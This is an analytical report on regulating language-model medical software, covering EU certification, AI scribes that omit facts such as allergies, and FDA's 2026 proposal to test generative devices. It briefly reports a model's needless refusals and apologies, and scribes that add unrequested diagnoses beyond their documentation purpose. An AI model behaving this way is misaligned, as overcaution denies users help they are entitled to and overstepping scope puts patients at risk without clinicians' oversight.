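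Products already on the market get further protection from the high-risk duties. As Gassner described the original text, a device sold before August 2026 would come under them only if its design or intended purpose changed significantly after that date. The postponement affects the dates in his account, but the principle gives manufacturers an awkward incentive to keep an old model, because replacing it with a safer one may trigger the new duties.

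A second reform could remove most of these duties from medical devices before they take effect. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of the MDR that would also move medical devices to a part of the AI Act where the high-risk duties do not apply directly. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal. In September 2026, as EU health ministers met, the German testing industry's association warned against this move in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (TÜV-Verband, 2026). Its members earn money from testing and certification, so they have an interest in the outcome. But the AI Act does cover some topics, such as data governance, in more detail than the MDR, and the revised MDR would need to cover them if the exemption passed.

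The same proposal would rewrite Rule 11. A Commission official quoted by RAPS said the aim was to match software classes to clinical risk and avoid high classes for software that has little effect on patients. Decision-support software that moved down to class I would no longer need assessment by a notified body. It would also stop being high-risk under the AI Act, because that status depends on needing the assessment. Prof. Valmed would probably benefit little, since its intended purpose includes critical conditions.

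### Other language model products

The next certificates went to software with narrower tasks. Tandem Health, which sells AI documentation tools, obtained a class IIa certificate in February 2026 for a product that suggests diagnosis and procedure codes after a consultation. The company's *Tandems Coding Assistant is now MDR Class IIa certified* calls it the second product built on a language model to reach class II, and explains that Rule 11 applies because clinicians who later review the patient's history will use the codes. Tandem Health intends to keep releasing improvements daily instead of moving to the quarterly releases it considers typical at higher classes, but it doesn't explain how it will decide which improvements its notified body must see before release.

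Several other certificates and registrations are easy to mistake for certification of a language model. Infermedica's *Not all AI is created equal* announces class IIb certification for a triage platform, which is similar to the clinic's messaging assistant, but does not describe it as a language model. HospiMedica's *AI-Native EHR Achieves EU Medical Device Certification* (2026) reports a class IIa certificate for a health record system with built-in AI and does not mention a language model either. Nordic Life Science's *Gosta Lab’s AI Operating System registered as medical device in EUDAMED* concerns an entry in the EU's device database. Manufacturers of class I devices register there too, so an entry alone does not show that a notified body has examined the product.

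Later in 2026, Tandem obtained a second class IIa certificate, for software that listens to a consultation and writes the clinical note. Tandem Health's *Tandem’s AI Scribe is the first in Europe to reach EU MDR* argues that such software belongs in class IIa because clinicians base future decisions on the note.

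## AI scribes and the line between documentation and a medical device

In *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (29 July 2026), the UK regulator, the MHRA, concludes that a product intended only to summarise a consultation is not a medical device. That guidance covers England, Wales and Scotland, while EU device law still applies in Northern Ireland. Tandem Health argues that software for writing clinical notes belongs in class IIa under EU law. If that is right, the same product could need a notified body's certificate in Northern Ireland even though it is not a medical device in the rest of the UK.

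### From conversation to note

An AI scribe, or ambient scribe, listens to a consultation and drafts the documents the clinician would otherwise type. Suppose a man sees his GP about a sore knee and, while they discuss painkillers, mentions that amoxicillin once made his lips swell. Amoxicillin is a penicillin, and swollen lips can be a sign of a serious allergy.

The scribe records the conversation and may cut out background noise, long silences and interruptions. Speech recognition turns the recording into a transcript, and a language model drafts a note from it, often under a template's headings. MHRA observes that these products are increasingly built on general-purpose models. Many scribes are therefore probably wrappers. According to NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, the draft may take its content directly from the transcript or combine information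 into something new. Some products also suggest clinical codes, write referral letters, fill in fields in the patient's record or propose next steps. The GP should read and correct the draft before relying on it.

The allergy can be lost at several of these stages. The microphone may not pick it up, the transcript may contain the wrong drug name, or the language model may leave it out of a note about a knee. Better audio would not prevent the last error, because any summary has to leave out most of the conversation. NHS England also warns of notes that add false information, such as recording a patient's hypothetical remark as a confirmed diagnosis.

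### Where each regulator sees a medical purpose

| What the software does | Great Britain | United States | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribes the consultation | Not a device | Probably administrative | Not a device |
| Summarises it in a note | Not a device | Probably administrative | Not a device |
| Drafts a letter using the patient's record | Not a device | Probably not a device | Not a device if it doesn't judge which history is relevant |
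| Suggests codes for conditions named aloud | Not a device | Probably administrative | Not a device |
| Suggests a diagnosis nobody mentioned | Device | Depends on the details | Device, sometimes exempt from registration |
| Orders tests without a clinician's approval | Device | Probably a device | Device |

England had a stricter policy until July 2026. Under guidance that NHS England first issued in April 2025, a scribe was a device if it produced summaries for a medical purpose, according to Sinclair McAusland's *AI-Enabled Ambient Scribing in Healthcare*. Under the second version, a plain transcript was probably not a device, because a qualified user can easily verify it, but generative summarisation "likely would qualify". Slides by the researcher Prictor record that in June 2025 NHS England told health service organisations to stop using unregistered scribes immediately. NHS England's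 national registry opened in January 2026, according to the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Latest news*. Suppliers needed at least a class I registration to join it.

The maker of TORTUS, a scribe that took part in a regulatory trial, had declared it a class I device, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*. The preprint *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* identified 118 scribe products, but the makers of only nine explicitly claimed class I status. It found only six of those nine on the MHRA's register. Some of the 118 were not available in the UK, and others may have been registered without being advertised as such, but a buyer could not have relied on marketing to tell which products complied. NHS England's registry offered limited help because suppliers certified themselves and NHS England checked only that their entries were complete.

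The MHRA now draws the line at information beyond what the clinician and patient discussed. A scribe can suggest the code for asthma if someone said "asthma", but the exemption does not cover a scribe that deduces asthma from a description of wheezing at night. A product also becomes a device if its manufacturer advertises that its summaries guide diagnosis, even if it works exactly like a competitor's clerical product, and a disclaimer does not undo the claim. 8fold Governance's *MHRA Ambient Voice Technology Guidance 2026* (2026) reports that, since the change, the registry no longer requires every supplier to declare that it meets device rules.

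FDA has not drawn such an explicit line. The US exclusion for administrative support, which FDA's *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019) quotes in full, lists billing, appointment schedules and similar tasks but not clinical notes. FDA's 2024 briefing paper listed "facilitating clinical documentation" among administrative functions, but the paper was not policy. A separate exclusion covers electronic records that are equivalent to a paper chart, but only if the software does not interpret or analyse them for diagnosis or treatment. A scribe's maker can argue that the summaries it produces are for documentation, even though writing them takes some interpretation.

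The closest example to an AI scribe in FDA's 2026 decision support guidance is software that drafts a summary of a radiologist's findings for the report and adds a specific diagnostic recommendation based on clinical guidelines. FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against this software as long as a clinician reviews and finalises the text and the software does not analyse the image itself. Covington considers this a sign that FDA is open to documentation tools, but finds it unclear how FDA views the full range of them.

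The MHRA gives as an example of a device a very similar product that drafts a report from dictation and test results, then suggests diagnoses for the clinician to review. This product shows little or none of its reasoning, which would also count against it under the US requirement for independent review. But the MHRA also treats a scribe with a "generated insights" option as a device, without mentioning hidden reasoning. The two agencies therefore seem to disagree more about suggested diagnoses than about notes.

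Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), uses many of the same examples as the MHRA but is stricter about patients' records. In its example of a clerical scribe, the software can put existing information into a discharge letter but "does not determine what is relevant" from the record. A language model can't easily meet that condition when it reduces hundreds of pages of records to a one-page letter, because it has to choose what to include.

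### An omitted allergy

Suppose the model leaves the amoxicillin reaction out of the note. The GP is running late, sees that the note describes the knee accurately and approves it. Four months later the man goes to an out-of-hours clinic with a chest infection. The doctor there finds no allergy in his record and prescribes amoxicillin, which could kill him.

Under ISO 14971, the incomplete note is the hazard, and the hazardous situation arises when the second doctor relies on it. The doctor or pharmacist could still prevent the harm by asking about allergies, or the patient could recognise the drug's name. Prescribing software can also check a new prescription against the patient's allergies, but only those in the record. If the GP relied on the scribe to record the reaction, it will be missing there too, and no alert will appear. FDA lists drug-allergy alerts as an example of exempt decision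 support, so in the United States both the scribe and the alert software could be outside device regulation.

Nobody in this sequence used the scribe to diagnose or treat anyone, and the MHRA accepts that a summary can be useful for clinical decisions without having a medical purpose. It compares this with software that reproduces a medical text digitally, which is not a device even if a doctor uses the text to make a diagnosis. The comparison is weak here because a summary, unlike a faithful copy, leaves things out.

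The Royal College of Physicians makes a similar objection in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*. The college calls scribes "inference machines" because they infer what is important enough to include. It also warns that similar products may face different rules depending on how companies market them, and that more of the responsibility for harm will fall on clinicians and hospitals.

How much this matters depends on how often scribes omit such facts. NHS England lists missing critical information as a clinical hazard. It advises buyers to ask suppliers for evidence on errors and omissions, including validation by clinicians, and to audit notes themselves, but it gives no typical error or omission rate and sets no maximum. An overall rate would not be enough to judge safety, because a scribe that omits one fact in a hundred may be excellent if the missing facts are holiday plans but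 dangerous if they are allergies.

### Whether clinician review is enough

Two good arguments against applying device rules to scribes are that a clinician reviews every note and that the notes clinicians write themselves are also incomplete. GPs forgot to record allergies long before AI scribes existed, so the fair comparison for a note the GP approves is the note the GP would have typed.

Whether a scribe improves the records depends on how many of its omissions GPs notice and restore. Suppose, using invented figures, that GPs who type their own notes leave out 3% of the allergies that patients mention, and a scribe leaves out 4%. If GPs restore half of the scribe's omissions, 2% of allergies remain missing and the records are better than typed ones. If they restore only one in ten, 3.6% remain missing and the records are worse. The two methods leave out the same share when GPs restore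 a quarter of the scribe's omissions.

GPs will probably catch fewer omissions than inventions. A GP who reads about an operation that the patient never had can recognise the error, but to notice a missing allergy the GP has to remember it, perhaps at the end of a clinic with a dozen other patients. FDA counts this kind of error, failing to act because the system gave no prompt, among the effects of automation bias. A GP who compared each draft with the full transcript would catch more, but would lose much of the time the scribe had saved.

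*Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter from NHS England and the MHRA, makes users responsible for checking any output before anyone relies on it for care. The two bodies also tell hospital boards to consider automation bias, but they don't ask boards to measure how well the checking works. A hospital could do so fairly cheaply by deleting an allergy from some of the draft notes in a simulated clinic and counting how many doctors put it back.

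The comparison with hand-written notes also leaves out scale. A forgetful GP affects their own patients, but a change to a model could make a scribe omit the same kind of fact in every clinic that uses it. The joint letter partly addresses this by advising NHS organisations to secure contractual rights to deal with changes in performance, including when a supplier updates its AI model.

Even so, full device review of a product that only writes notes would probably be disproportionate, and England was not demanding it before July 2026, since Class I status required no outside assessment. Suppliers of digital products to the NHS must meet a clinical safety standard, DCB0129, whether or not their product is a device. A companion standard, DCB0160, requires the hospital to keep a hazard log and monitor the product. The main duty that the manufacturer of a clerical scribe avoids is the legal duty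 under device law to monitor its product after sale. That duty matters because an omission like the missing allergy may come to light only months later, in a different clinic.

Manufacturers can reduce the risk without turning their scribes into medical devices. Software could extract every drug and allergy from the transcript and require the GP to accept or reject each one before signing the note. The GP would then see the amoxicillin reaction even if the summary omitted it, unless the extraction missed it too. The MHRA treats structured data of this kind, including prompts about potentially missing information, as administrative.

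### Adding a suggested diagnosis

Suppose the scribe's maker adds a button that lists possible causes of the man's knee pain. In Great Britain this gives the product a medical purpose, even with a warning beside the button that doctors should not rely on it. If the product allows "direct diagnosis", it is in class IIa and needs certification by an outside body; otherwise it is in class I. The MHRA interprets "direct diagnosis" to cover software that provides decisive information for a diagnosis, or whose maker claims that it supports a clinician's diagnostic work. The MHRA tells manufacturers to consider each function, but in its examples it reaches one conclusion about the whole product, so the note-writing part would apparently become part of a regulated device.

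US law treats each function of a product separately. Developers using FDA's *Digital Health Policy Navigator* repeat its questions for each one. Section 520(o)(2) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act bars FDA from regulating a non-device software function as a device just because the same product contains a device function, as FDA's *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020) explains. The diagnosis button might qualify for the decision support exemption or for enforcement discretion. If it did not, FDA would review the button and could also assess how the note affects it.

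If the button works from the drafted note, a symptom missing from the note could produce a wrong list of causes, and the manufacturer would have to include that possibility in its risk analysis. FDA recommends keeping device functions as separate as possible, which here could mean giving the button the full transcript instead of the note. Under either design, FDA's review would not cover the allergy, because the later prescriber's mistake has nothing to do with the list of causes of knee pain. The review would therefore miss the harm that the note is most likely to cause by itself.

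In Australia, a scribe may contain both device and non-device functions, and the manufacturer must describe the purpose of each. The Therapeutic Goods Administration states that a product becomes a medical device when an update adds a therapeutic use. The developer must then stop supplying it until it is on the national register, remove the feature, or qualify for the decision-support exemption. To qualify, the software may only make recommendations to health professionals, may not analyse information from another medical device, and must show how it generated each recommendation. Exempt software is still legally a medical device and must meet basic safety and performance requirements.

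Many suppliers seem to have added such features without going through any of this. Rheumatology Republic's *Vendors want AI scribe clarity, welcome TGA review* quotes a 2025 government report that found scribes frequently offered diagnoses and treatment options, potentially in breach of the law. After a year of discussions with companies, the TGA announced in August 2026 that it was moving to compliance action. Tracey Duffy, head of its product quality division, cited "scope creep" and a lack of monitoring, according to The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026).

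A scribe can also go beyond documentation without any new feature. Many let users type instructions about the style or content of a note, and a GP could use these to ask what might be wrong with a patient's knee. The MHRA does not automatically treat such misuse, or an unprompted diagnosis in a draft, as giving the product a new purpose, but it expects manufacturers to design their products to guard against both. NHS England suggests restricting the format of the output. This is likely to work better than written instructions to the model, which were unreliable in Weissman and colleagues' experiment.

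## FDA's 2026 proposal to test generative devices as clinicians are tested

In *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper published on 18 August 2026, FDA asks whether it could assess generative devices in a similar way to doctors. Examiners test a sample of a doctor's knowledge, and senior colleagues supervise her early work. She then treats people whose problems no examiner described in advance. The idea suits products like the clinic's messaging assistant, whose manufacturer can't list what patients will write.

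The paper has no legal force. FDA states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no policy change. The agency also leaves open whether it already has the legal authority to do what the paper describes. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks that the ideas about testing before sale fit FDA's existing processes but that those about monitoring after sale may need new authority.

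### The 2024 committee meeting

The proposal grew out of a meeting of FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, on 20 and 21 November 2024. According to Hogan Lovells, a law firm, FDA asked the panel what a manufacturer should submit before selling a device, given that foundation models change over time and little may be known about their training data.

RAPS's *Generative AI* (2024) reports that panel members disagreed over whether accountability for generative devices lay with FDA, manufacturers or the health systems that use them. Some questioned whether FDA should be involved at all, because it does not regulate the practice of medicine. RAPS reported from the second day that the panel's chair, Bhatt, wanted members to start working out how to monitor generative products after sale.

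In its paper, FDA partly answers the members who doubted its role by writing that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". But it borrows its method of assessment from how clinicians are regulated.

### The risk grid

FDA would first place each function on a grid with two axes. One axis shows how independently the function acts. At the low end, software gives information, such as a score for a patient's risk of heart disease, without pointing to an action. Functions that direct the user to do something rank higher, followed by those that act under a clinician's supervision and, at the high end, those that act alone. The other axis shows how much harm, from limited to severe, could follow if someone relied on a wrong output.

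Four of FDA's examples, as Innolitics describes them, show how the axes work together. Advice about hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, presumably because a wrong answer usually prolongs the itching by only a few days. Advice on whether chest pain needs a trip to the emergency department ranks high, even though the software only produces text. Software that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat without a clinician acts with the highest level of independence, but it ranks below software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke on its own.

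The messaging assistant is similar to the chest pain example. It uses a self-care label to advise the woman with the sore calf to stay at home, and on a Sunday evening no clinician reads the label before she does.

Several circumstances could move a function up the grid. FDA is considering whether the same output poses more risk to patients than to clinicians, because patients are less able to judge it, and more to generalists than to specialists. A conversation can also drift from general information towards instructions, so FDA would assess realistic conversations from start to finish. Hall Render adds that FDA singles out measurements and laboratory test functions. A blood pressure estimate contains no instructions, but a user without a second instrument can't tell if it is wrong.

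Lenz compares the grid to ISO 14971, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. She argues that more independent software gets less oversight, so its wrong outputs are more likely to cause harm. That is true if all else is equal, but the grid leaves out how often the software is wrong. Suppose a tool that advises nurses is wrong in 10% of cases and the nurses catch half of the errors, while a tool that acts alone is wrong in 1% of cases and nobody catches any. The second tool causes a fifth as many wrong actions, even though it is higher on the grid. A manufacturer can use the grid to decide how much evidence to collect, but still needs that evidence to establish the risk.

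The grid also doesn't determine whether a function is a device. Covington points out that FDA doesn't specify how much evidence each region of the grid would require, or how the regions relate to the three legal risk classes. The international forum's older categories for software had a similar layout, but they covered only software that supplies information, not software that prescribes.

### Ten things to test

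FDA would then have the manufacturer run benchmarks, which are reusable tests that involve no patients. The benchmarks would have to test "the final user-facing device, as configured and intended to be deployed", and a foundation model's scores alone would not be enough.

This makes sense because prompts, retrieval, guardrails, workflow and the user interface all help shape a device's performance, according to the law firm WSGR. An interface can make a model perform worse, as when GPT-5.2 did much worse on an emergency once it had to pick a letter. It can also make up for a model's weakness, for instance with a coded rule that sends patients with possible clots to a nurse. The disadvantage is the amount of work, since a hundred wrappers built on one model would need a hundred sets of tests. A manufacturer that rewrote its system prompt would also have to decide which tests to repeat.

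FDA proposes ten elements and would choose among them based on the device's purpose and risk. The last column of the table shows how each element would apply to the messaging assistant.

| Element | What FDA wants to test | A test for the messaging assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising danger | Time taken to escalate, false reassurance, too little or too much escalation | A patient with a hot calf insists it is only a strain |
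| Staying within scope | Manipulative prompts, drift in long conversations, refusing too much | A patient begs for a drug dose |
| Handling uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated information | A patient quotes advice that has since changed |
| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special groups of patients | The patient with calf pain is pregnant |
| Gathering information | Follow-up questions, settling on an explanation too early | The message is only "my leg hurts" |
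| Working with numbers | Doses, unit conversions, implausible values | A patient reports a temperature of 101 with no unit |
| Communication | Reading level, empathy, pressure, excessive trust | The reply must make sense to a poor reader |
| Reliability | Repeated runs, rewording, order of the input | The same message, with its sentences reversed |
| Performance across groups | Demographics, dialects, accents, literacy | The patient is writing in a second language |
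| Acting through tools | Planning within safe limits, noticing tool errors, human checks before irreversible steps | The tool that pages the nurse returns an error |

FDA groups the first three elements under safety, the next four under clinical proficiency and the next two under generalisability. The tenth applies only to devices that carry out tasks in several steps.

The list covers many of the failures in the earlier cases. A test of staying within scope would have exposed the device-like answers in Weissman and colleagues' experiment, and Llama-3's needless apologies would also have failed it. For UpDoc, the ability to work with numbers would matter most, since recording a reading of 65 as 165 can change a dose. The list is weaker on omissions. A scribe that leaves out an allergy fails a test of clinical knowledge or information gathering only if the tester included an allergy in the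 conversation and checked for it in the note.

FDA says public benchmarks suffer from contamination, saturation and lack of representativeness. A benchmark is contaminated when the model saw its questions in training, and saturated when nearly every model gets nearly everything right, so the scores no longer separate good products from mediocre ones. To reduce contamination, FDA asks whether independent organisations could keep test sets secret and run parts of the assessment. A shared secret test would also let reviewers compare products, which they can't do when every company writes its own. But a test that fits all triage products would have to leave out details specific to one clinic, such as its opening hours and its patients' languages.

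FDA would expect manufacturers to set their test methods and pass marks in advance. Graders, whether people or language models, should be independent of both the manufacturer and the developer of the underlying model. An OpenAI model therefore probably couldn't grade a device built on another OpenAI model. Innolitics, which has argued for using language models as graders since 2024, suggests that experts could grade 1,000 of 10,000 reports and use them to train a model that grades the rest. This would make large tests affordable, but if the grader and the device make the same mistakes, grading more answers will not reveal them.

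A more basic omission, according to Lenz, is that FDA doesn't discuss how to write design requirements for a device whose output varies and whose components keep changing. A manufacturer should derive its pass marks from those requirements, and she thinks FDA should have addressed how to write them before turning to risk and testing. Under the ten elements, the messaging assistant's manufacturer should test for missed emergencies, but the elements, like ISO 14971 and the European certificate, don't set a limit on how many misses are acceptable.

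### Testing with real patients' cases

A device can pass every benchmark and still fail in a clinic, so FDA adds a second stage that it calls clinical confirmation. It lists five forms, in rising order of rigour and of patients' exposure to the device:

1. Retrospective evaluation runs the device on real patients' past data, with synthetic cases added where real ones are scarce.
2. Shadow deployment runs it on live cases, but hides its output from everyone involved in care.
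3. Standardised patient interactions use trained actors, as medical schools do.
4. Clinician adjudication has doctors judge the device's output on real cases.
5. A prospective study follows patients whose care involves the device, and sometimes assigns them at random to have it or not.

FDA says a prospective study may not be necessary for every device. But the five forms are used to answer different questions, so a manufacturer can't simply choose the cheapest one that its position on the grid allows.

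Old messages can show whether the messaging assistant labels the calf message correctly, but not whether its follow-up questions work, because the patients who wrote them aren't there to answer. Shadow deployment has the same limitation, but it uses the messages that patients are sending now. At 200 emergencies a month, three months of shadow deployment would supply 600, enough to clearly distinguish a model that misses 10% of emergencies (about 60) from one that misses 1% (about six). It could not confirm a miss rate of 0.1%, because even a model that caught all 600 could have a true miss rate of about 0.5%. By the end of those three months, the supplier of a model like GPT-4o could have announced its retirement and shut it down.

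Actors can hold a conversation, but they know they aren't ill and don't have to decide whether to spend the night in a hospital. Only a prospective study would show how many patients follow wrong advice and how many are harmed. These are the two inputs to the assistant's risk estimate that nobody has measured. FDA would have a strong reason to ask for such a study for a function this high on the grid.

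FDA also wants to use simulated patients in automated tests and asks how manufacturers should account for the ways they differ from real patients. The difference was large in Bean and colleagues' study.

The result of each test depends on what FDA compares the device with. For questions with no single correct answer, Innolitics reports two candidates: a panel of clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care, or "a median clinician in practice". The panel is the harder comparison because experts who confer usually do better than one working alone in routine practice.

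A device can match the median clinician's error rate but make different errors. A nurse and the assistant might each miss 5% of emergencies, but the nurse's misses might be scattered among hard cases at the end of long shifts, while the assistant might miss the same kind of clot every time, in every clinic that uses it. Digital Health Insights also finds it unclear how comparing a device with the median clinician would fit with legal liability when the device harms someone, or whether the comparison would satisfy patients.

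Another option is to compare the device with the care patients would get without it, even if that is no care at all. This could favor the assistant, because on a Sunday the alternative to its advice may be a message that nobody reads. It could also mislead if some of those patients would otherwise have phoned a helpline or gone straight to hospital. FDA adds that for some products the right measure is how the clinician and the software perform together. This seems essential for a literature chatbot or a scribe, because the case for leaving either unregulated depends on a clinician checking its output.

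### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after it

FDA is considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative device's benefits and risks if its manufacturer monitors it closely after sale. Of the paper's ideas, this one has the largest practical consequences. FDA presented the paper as part of the Trump administration's effort to use AI to bring new medical products to market faster, so the agency has a political as well as a scientific reason to favor this idea.

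The proposal describes three ways to monitor a device. The manufacturer could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after events such as a change of model. Independent clinicians could review samples of real conversations. Statistical checks could look for drift, a gradual change in the patients, the data or the model that makes the device less accurate. FDA also asks whether other AI systems could do some of the supervising, and who would evaluate those systems.

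Innolitics strongly favours the trade. A study before sale measures one model version on one group of patients, months before launch, and paying for it can bankrupt a small company before the company earns anything. Monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted, and it continues after the model changes. Innolitics has an interest here, since it helps companies get such devices cleared, and it proposed the same trade to the 2024 committee. But the argument is strong for hosted models, because evidence about a version that no longer exists doesn't protect patients who use its replacement.

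With monitoring, patients are exposed to a fault before anyone finds it, and some faults are hard to find at all. In the earlier estimate, the messaging assistant gives wrong advice to 20 patients with emergencies among 10,000 messages a month. If clinicians review a random 200 messages each month, they will see none of those 20 in about two months out of three. They would do better to review only messages that mention pain, breathing or swelling and that the assistant labeled as self-care. Even then, they may not be able to recognize the error from the message alone, and a patient who goes to another hospital may never appear in the clinic's records.

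The trade is therefore most reasonable where errors are quick to notice and easy to reverse. Advice about poison ivy meets both conditions, but advice about chest pain meets neither, because the worst outcome is permanent and the clinic may not hear of it. If FDA used its own grid to decide how much uncertainty to accept, the products that most need testing before sale would often be the hardest to test.

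Lenz recalls that earlier FDA guidance made a similar offer, allowing data collected after sale to resolve remaining doubts about a device's effectiveness. In her experience, FDA has been reluctant to accept this in practice. She also notes that under the current quality system rule, a manufacturer must verify a released device again when it changes the design, but a generative device can drift without any deliberate change. According to Arnold & Porter, FDA is asking how manufacturers should share monitoring with clinicians, hospitals, professional societies and standards bodies. A plan that depends on all of them could easily leave nobody responsible for stopping the device when its results get worse.

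A pilot programme called TEMPO already applies a version of the trade. FDA announced it in December 2025, alongside a Medicare payment model for technology that helps people manage chronic conditions. Selected manufacturers, including makers of generative products, can ask FDA not to enforce the requirement for authorisation before sale while they collect data on patients' results and report it to the agency.

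The pilot should show whether companies can collect useful data under these terms, but its conditions make success more likely. FDA chooses the participants, and their products serve patients whose chronic conditions a health care organisation is already managing. If a blood pressure app gives poor advice, the patient's later readings may reveal it. Many patients use the messaging assistant only once, for a new problem, so a good result in the pilot would be little evidence of how safely the assistant could be sold untested.

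### What a licence would add

Innolitics names three academic sources that FDA cites for assessing devices by competency. Patel and Blumenthal published one in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2026, and Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed a licensure framework in *JAMA* the same year. Freyer, whose survey found 16 unapproved health applications, published the third with colleagues in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. It is about AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks in several steps.

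FDA's proposal adopts only part of the model used for clinicians, which according to Lenz includes training, licensure, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting. The discussion paper has rough equivalents for the exam, supervised practice and re-evaluation, but FDA would still authorise the product as a device.

A clinician's licence has to be renewed, whereas a 510(k) clearance does not expire. A licensing board also hears complaints and can suspend licence holders or restrict what they may do. A licence for the messaging assistant might require a nurse to read every message for the first year, then allow the assistant to answer minor medical complaints alone. It would lapse unless the manufacturer showed each year that the current version still performed well. Annual renewal would deal with replaced models better than a single clearance does, because it would not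 depend on anyone deciding that a particular change was significant.

Licensing would also create new problems. American states license doctors, so a state-based system might require a wrapper to qualify separately in many states, while a federal system would probably need a new law. A licence has force partly because a doctor who loses it loses a livelihood. With software, any penalty would have to fall on a company instead, and a wrapper involves at least two, its own developer and the developer of the underlying model.

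Both approaches assume that a good exam result predicts good practice. This is reasonable for doctors, partly because of things the exam doesn't test. Examiners know that the candidate has spent years with patients. They can also assume that someone who knows a hot, swollen calf may mean a clot will still suspect one when the patient describes the calf differently or mentions an irrelevant blood result.

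A language model's test results don't reliably predict how it will perform in use. Adding normal laboratory results stopped ChatGPT Health's crisis message from appearing, and the models in Bean and colleagues' study did much better alone than when people used them. A model may also have memorised the exam. Unlike a doctor, the model behind a wrapper may have been replaced since the wrapper was tested.

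A model can take a far longer exam than a doctor can. No doctor could answer 30,000 questions, each in several wordings, and then repeat them all the next night. FDA's reliability element makes use of this difference. The comparison with doctors is a good argument for testing a sample of cases rather than every case, but it is a poor guide to sample size. A few hundred questions may be enough to test a person with a medical degree but would be far too few for a model.

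### What the commenters want

FDA had received more than 500 comments by the time RAPS published *GenAI*, which describes competing views on how to regulate these devices. One industry response came from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation whose members include device manufacturers and foundation model suppliers.

The Chamber supports a grid but objects that manufacturers and reviewers would have no consistent basis for placing a device on it. For example, one company might describe the messaging assistant as sorting messages, which sounds like mere information, while another might describe an identical product as advising patients where to seek care. FDA would judge both by what they do, not how they are described, and the Chamber agrees that adding "talk to your doctor" changes nothing. But it also wants FDA to publish objective criteria with worked examples from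 different areas of medicine.

That request is sensible, but it conflicts somewhat with another of the Chamber's requests, that requirements increase gradually. The Chamber warns that sharp lines between categories would lead companies to design products around the lines instead of the risk, and objective criteria tend to produce sharp lines. Worked examples may be the best compromise, because a manufacturer can argue that its product falls between two of them.

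The Chamber also asks FDA not to treat a function as riskier just because a patient uses it. Information that a patient will discuss at a later appointment is safer than advice to change a dose today, but only if a clinician sees the output in time. Many products for patients sell because no clinician is available.

Its other main objection is to the word "competency", which it says implies a general, human-like ability. It prefers tests of specific tasks, such as gathering information, identifying treatments and recognising when a case is urgent. Those tasks overlap heavily with FDA's ten elements, so the two sides disagree more about the name than about the tests. The name still matters because a patient who reads that a chatbot has passed FDA's competency assessment may assume it can handle any medical question, even if FDA tested it only on triage.

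Clinicians are mainly concerned about who is held accountable. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, because the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. The AMA, the largest association of American doctors, called for oversight based on risk. The providers' position is reasonable, since a hospital can't inspect a model, but it is hard to reconcile with FDA's suggestion that clinicians and hospitals might share the monitoring. Hospitals also hold the records that show what happened to patients, and a developer without access to them could monitor only its model's output.

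Patients also commented, according to Reuter, but their priorities were clearer in a 2025 consultation on how to monitor AI devices in use. MedTech Dive reports that patients then asked for stronger reporting after sale, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the reporting, and device companies opposed new requirements. MedTech Dive also reported that patients at the 2024 committee meeting wanted to know when AI was involved in their care. None of the ten elements directly tests whether patients know this, so the messaging assistant could pass all of them even if patients believed that a nurse had written its replies.

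Specialists and researchers have been more willing than industry to change the system. After the 2024 meeting, the American College of Radiology told FDA to update its routes to market for generative products, while the device makers' association AdvaMed argued that the agency's existing powers were sufficient (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*). Peter Elkin, a professor of biomedical informatics at the University at Buffalo, told the 2024 committee that local governance probably mattered more than national rules, because values are often local. A hospital can check a product on its own patients, which isn't possible with a national exam. But small clinics, which may have the most use for an automated assistant, are the least able to do this.

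FDA does not appear to have issued draft guidance since the comment period closed on 19 October 2026. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September that the responses would inform future guidance, but gave no date. Covington warns that formal policy could take months or years. For AI devices in general, FDA published a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later. It authorised the first change control plans in 2020, before Congress wrote them into law. Generative devices could follow the same course, and the first few manufacturers to agree on a set of tests with FDA's reviewers could set the pattern for the rest.

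## Getting evidence from the supplier of the underlying model

FDA would test the finished device, and a wrapper's manufacturer answers to FDA for it, but the manufacturer has little of the supplier's evidence about the main component, the underlying model. The messaging assistant's model supplier, for example, knows what data it used in training, which tests the model failed, what other customers have complained about and when the next version is due. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the agency's August discussion paper lists limited visibility into third-party models among the risks of generative devices.

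FDA has been clearer about what information a manufacturer should submit than about how to get that information from a supplier. Its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends that the manufacturer describe the model, how the developer built it, the data used for training and testing, and the plan for monitoring it after sale. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted that the draft does not directly address third-party foundation models or the practical limits on disclosing where training data came from.

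### What OpenAI gives developers

OpenAI is a useful example because the assistant could easily run on one of its models. The company publishes a system card with each major model, a document describing the model's tests and known risks. The table draws on the GPT-5 card of August 2025, OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 and its notices to developers.

| The device file needs | What OpenAI provides | What is missing |
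|---|---|---|
| The exact version | A dated version name | A way to verify it |
| The origin of the training data | A short general description | The actual sources |
| Performance on the medical task | Scores on OpenAI's own health benchmark | Results for this task and these patients |
| Known defects | General limitations and accounts of some incidents | A list for each version |
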